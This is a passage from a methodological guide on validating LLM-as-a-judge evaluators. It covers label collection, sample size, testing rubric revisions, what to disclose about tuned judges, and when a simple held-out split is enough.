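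Companies differ in how often they collect labels. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes collecting them at major version updates. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes labelling about 300 outputs a week, with extra weight on new products. The sample includes outputs that the judge rejected, because people would otherwise never see its wrong rejections. When the judge's agreement with the labels falls too far, those labels go into the tuning data, so only labels collected later can fairly measure the retuned judge.

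Small samples often miss moderate changes. If the judge's agreement fell from 80% to 70%, a fresh sample of 100 answers to different questions would, more often than not, fail to show a significant drop, partly because the original test was also imprecise.

Language models can help revise a rubric, but the team should test each revision on labelled answers before adopting it. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a rubric, developed using human labels, that failed any report omitting a real risk. A model reviewing the rubric deleted that check as too vague, and the share of unanticipated omissions caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

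### What to disclose

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting framework, asks evaluators to explain how they divided their data, calibrated their judges and kept graders independent. For a tuned evaluator, a report should include:

- the number of questions, systems, annotators and labels in each part, and what the team kept together when splitting;
- what the team tuned, roughly how many versions it tried, and which labels it used for each choice;
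- how many times anyone consulted the final test;
- sensitivity and specificity, for each graded system where possible, with intervals that allow for repeated questions;
- whether annotators saw the evaluator's verdicts, and when the guideline last changed;
- whether the evaluator or a related model helped select or train any graded system;
- the evaluator's exact version and settings, and the dates of the labels.

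### When a simple split is enough

Hiding verdicts, splitting by question and saving one part for a single final test take little effort and no extra labels, so nearly every team should do all three. The shuffled-label run takes about 20 times as much computing as one tuning run, and leaving out each of six chatbots in turn takes six more runs. Fresh labels are usually the largest continuing expense.

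A simple split is enough when a team compares a few prompts, uses the judge only for research or internal monitoring, and can easily reverse a bad decision. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of bias in models' reasoning, used 21 labelled items to choose a judge and prompting method, and 86 for the final test. At 80% agreement, 86 independent items give a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a useful judge from a poor one, but not to tell two similar judges apart.

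With very few cases, even that split may not be worth making. Wahi skips the held-out set for suites of fewer than 20 cases, because one case in a held-out set of four to eight changes the score by 12 to 25 points. The team can then use every case for tuning, as long as it doesn't present the resulting score as a measure of accuracy.

The full sequence is worth the effort when a judge's scores will be used to train a model, decide whether a product is safe to release, or support a published ranking with small differences. In the retailer's case, a final result of 80% with a margin of 8.6 points would justify using the judge to find answers for staff to review, but not replacing one chatbot with another because the judge scored the new one two points higher.
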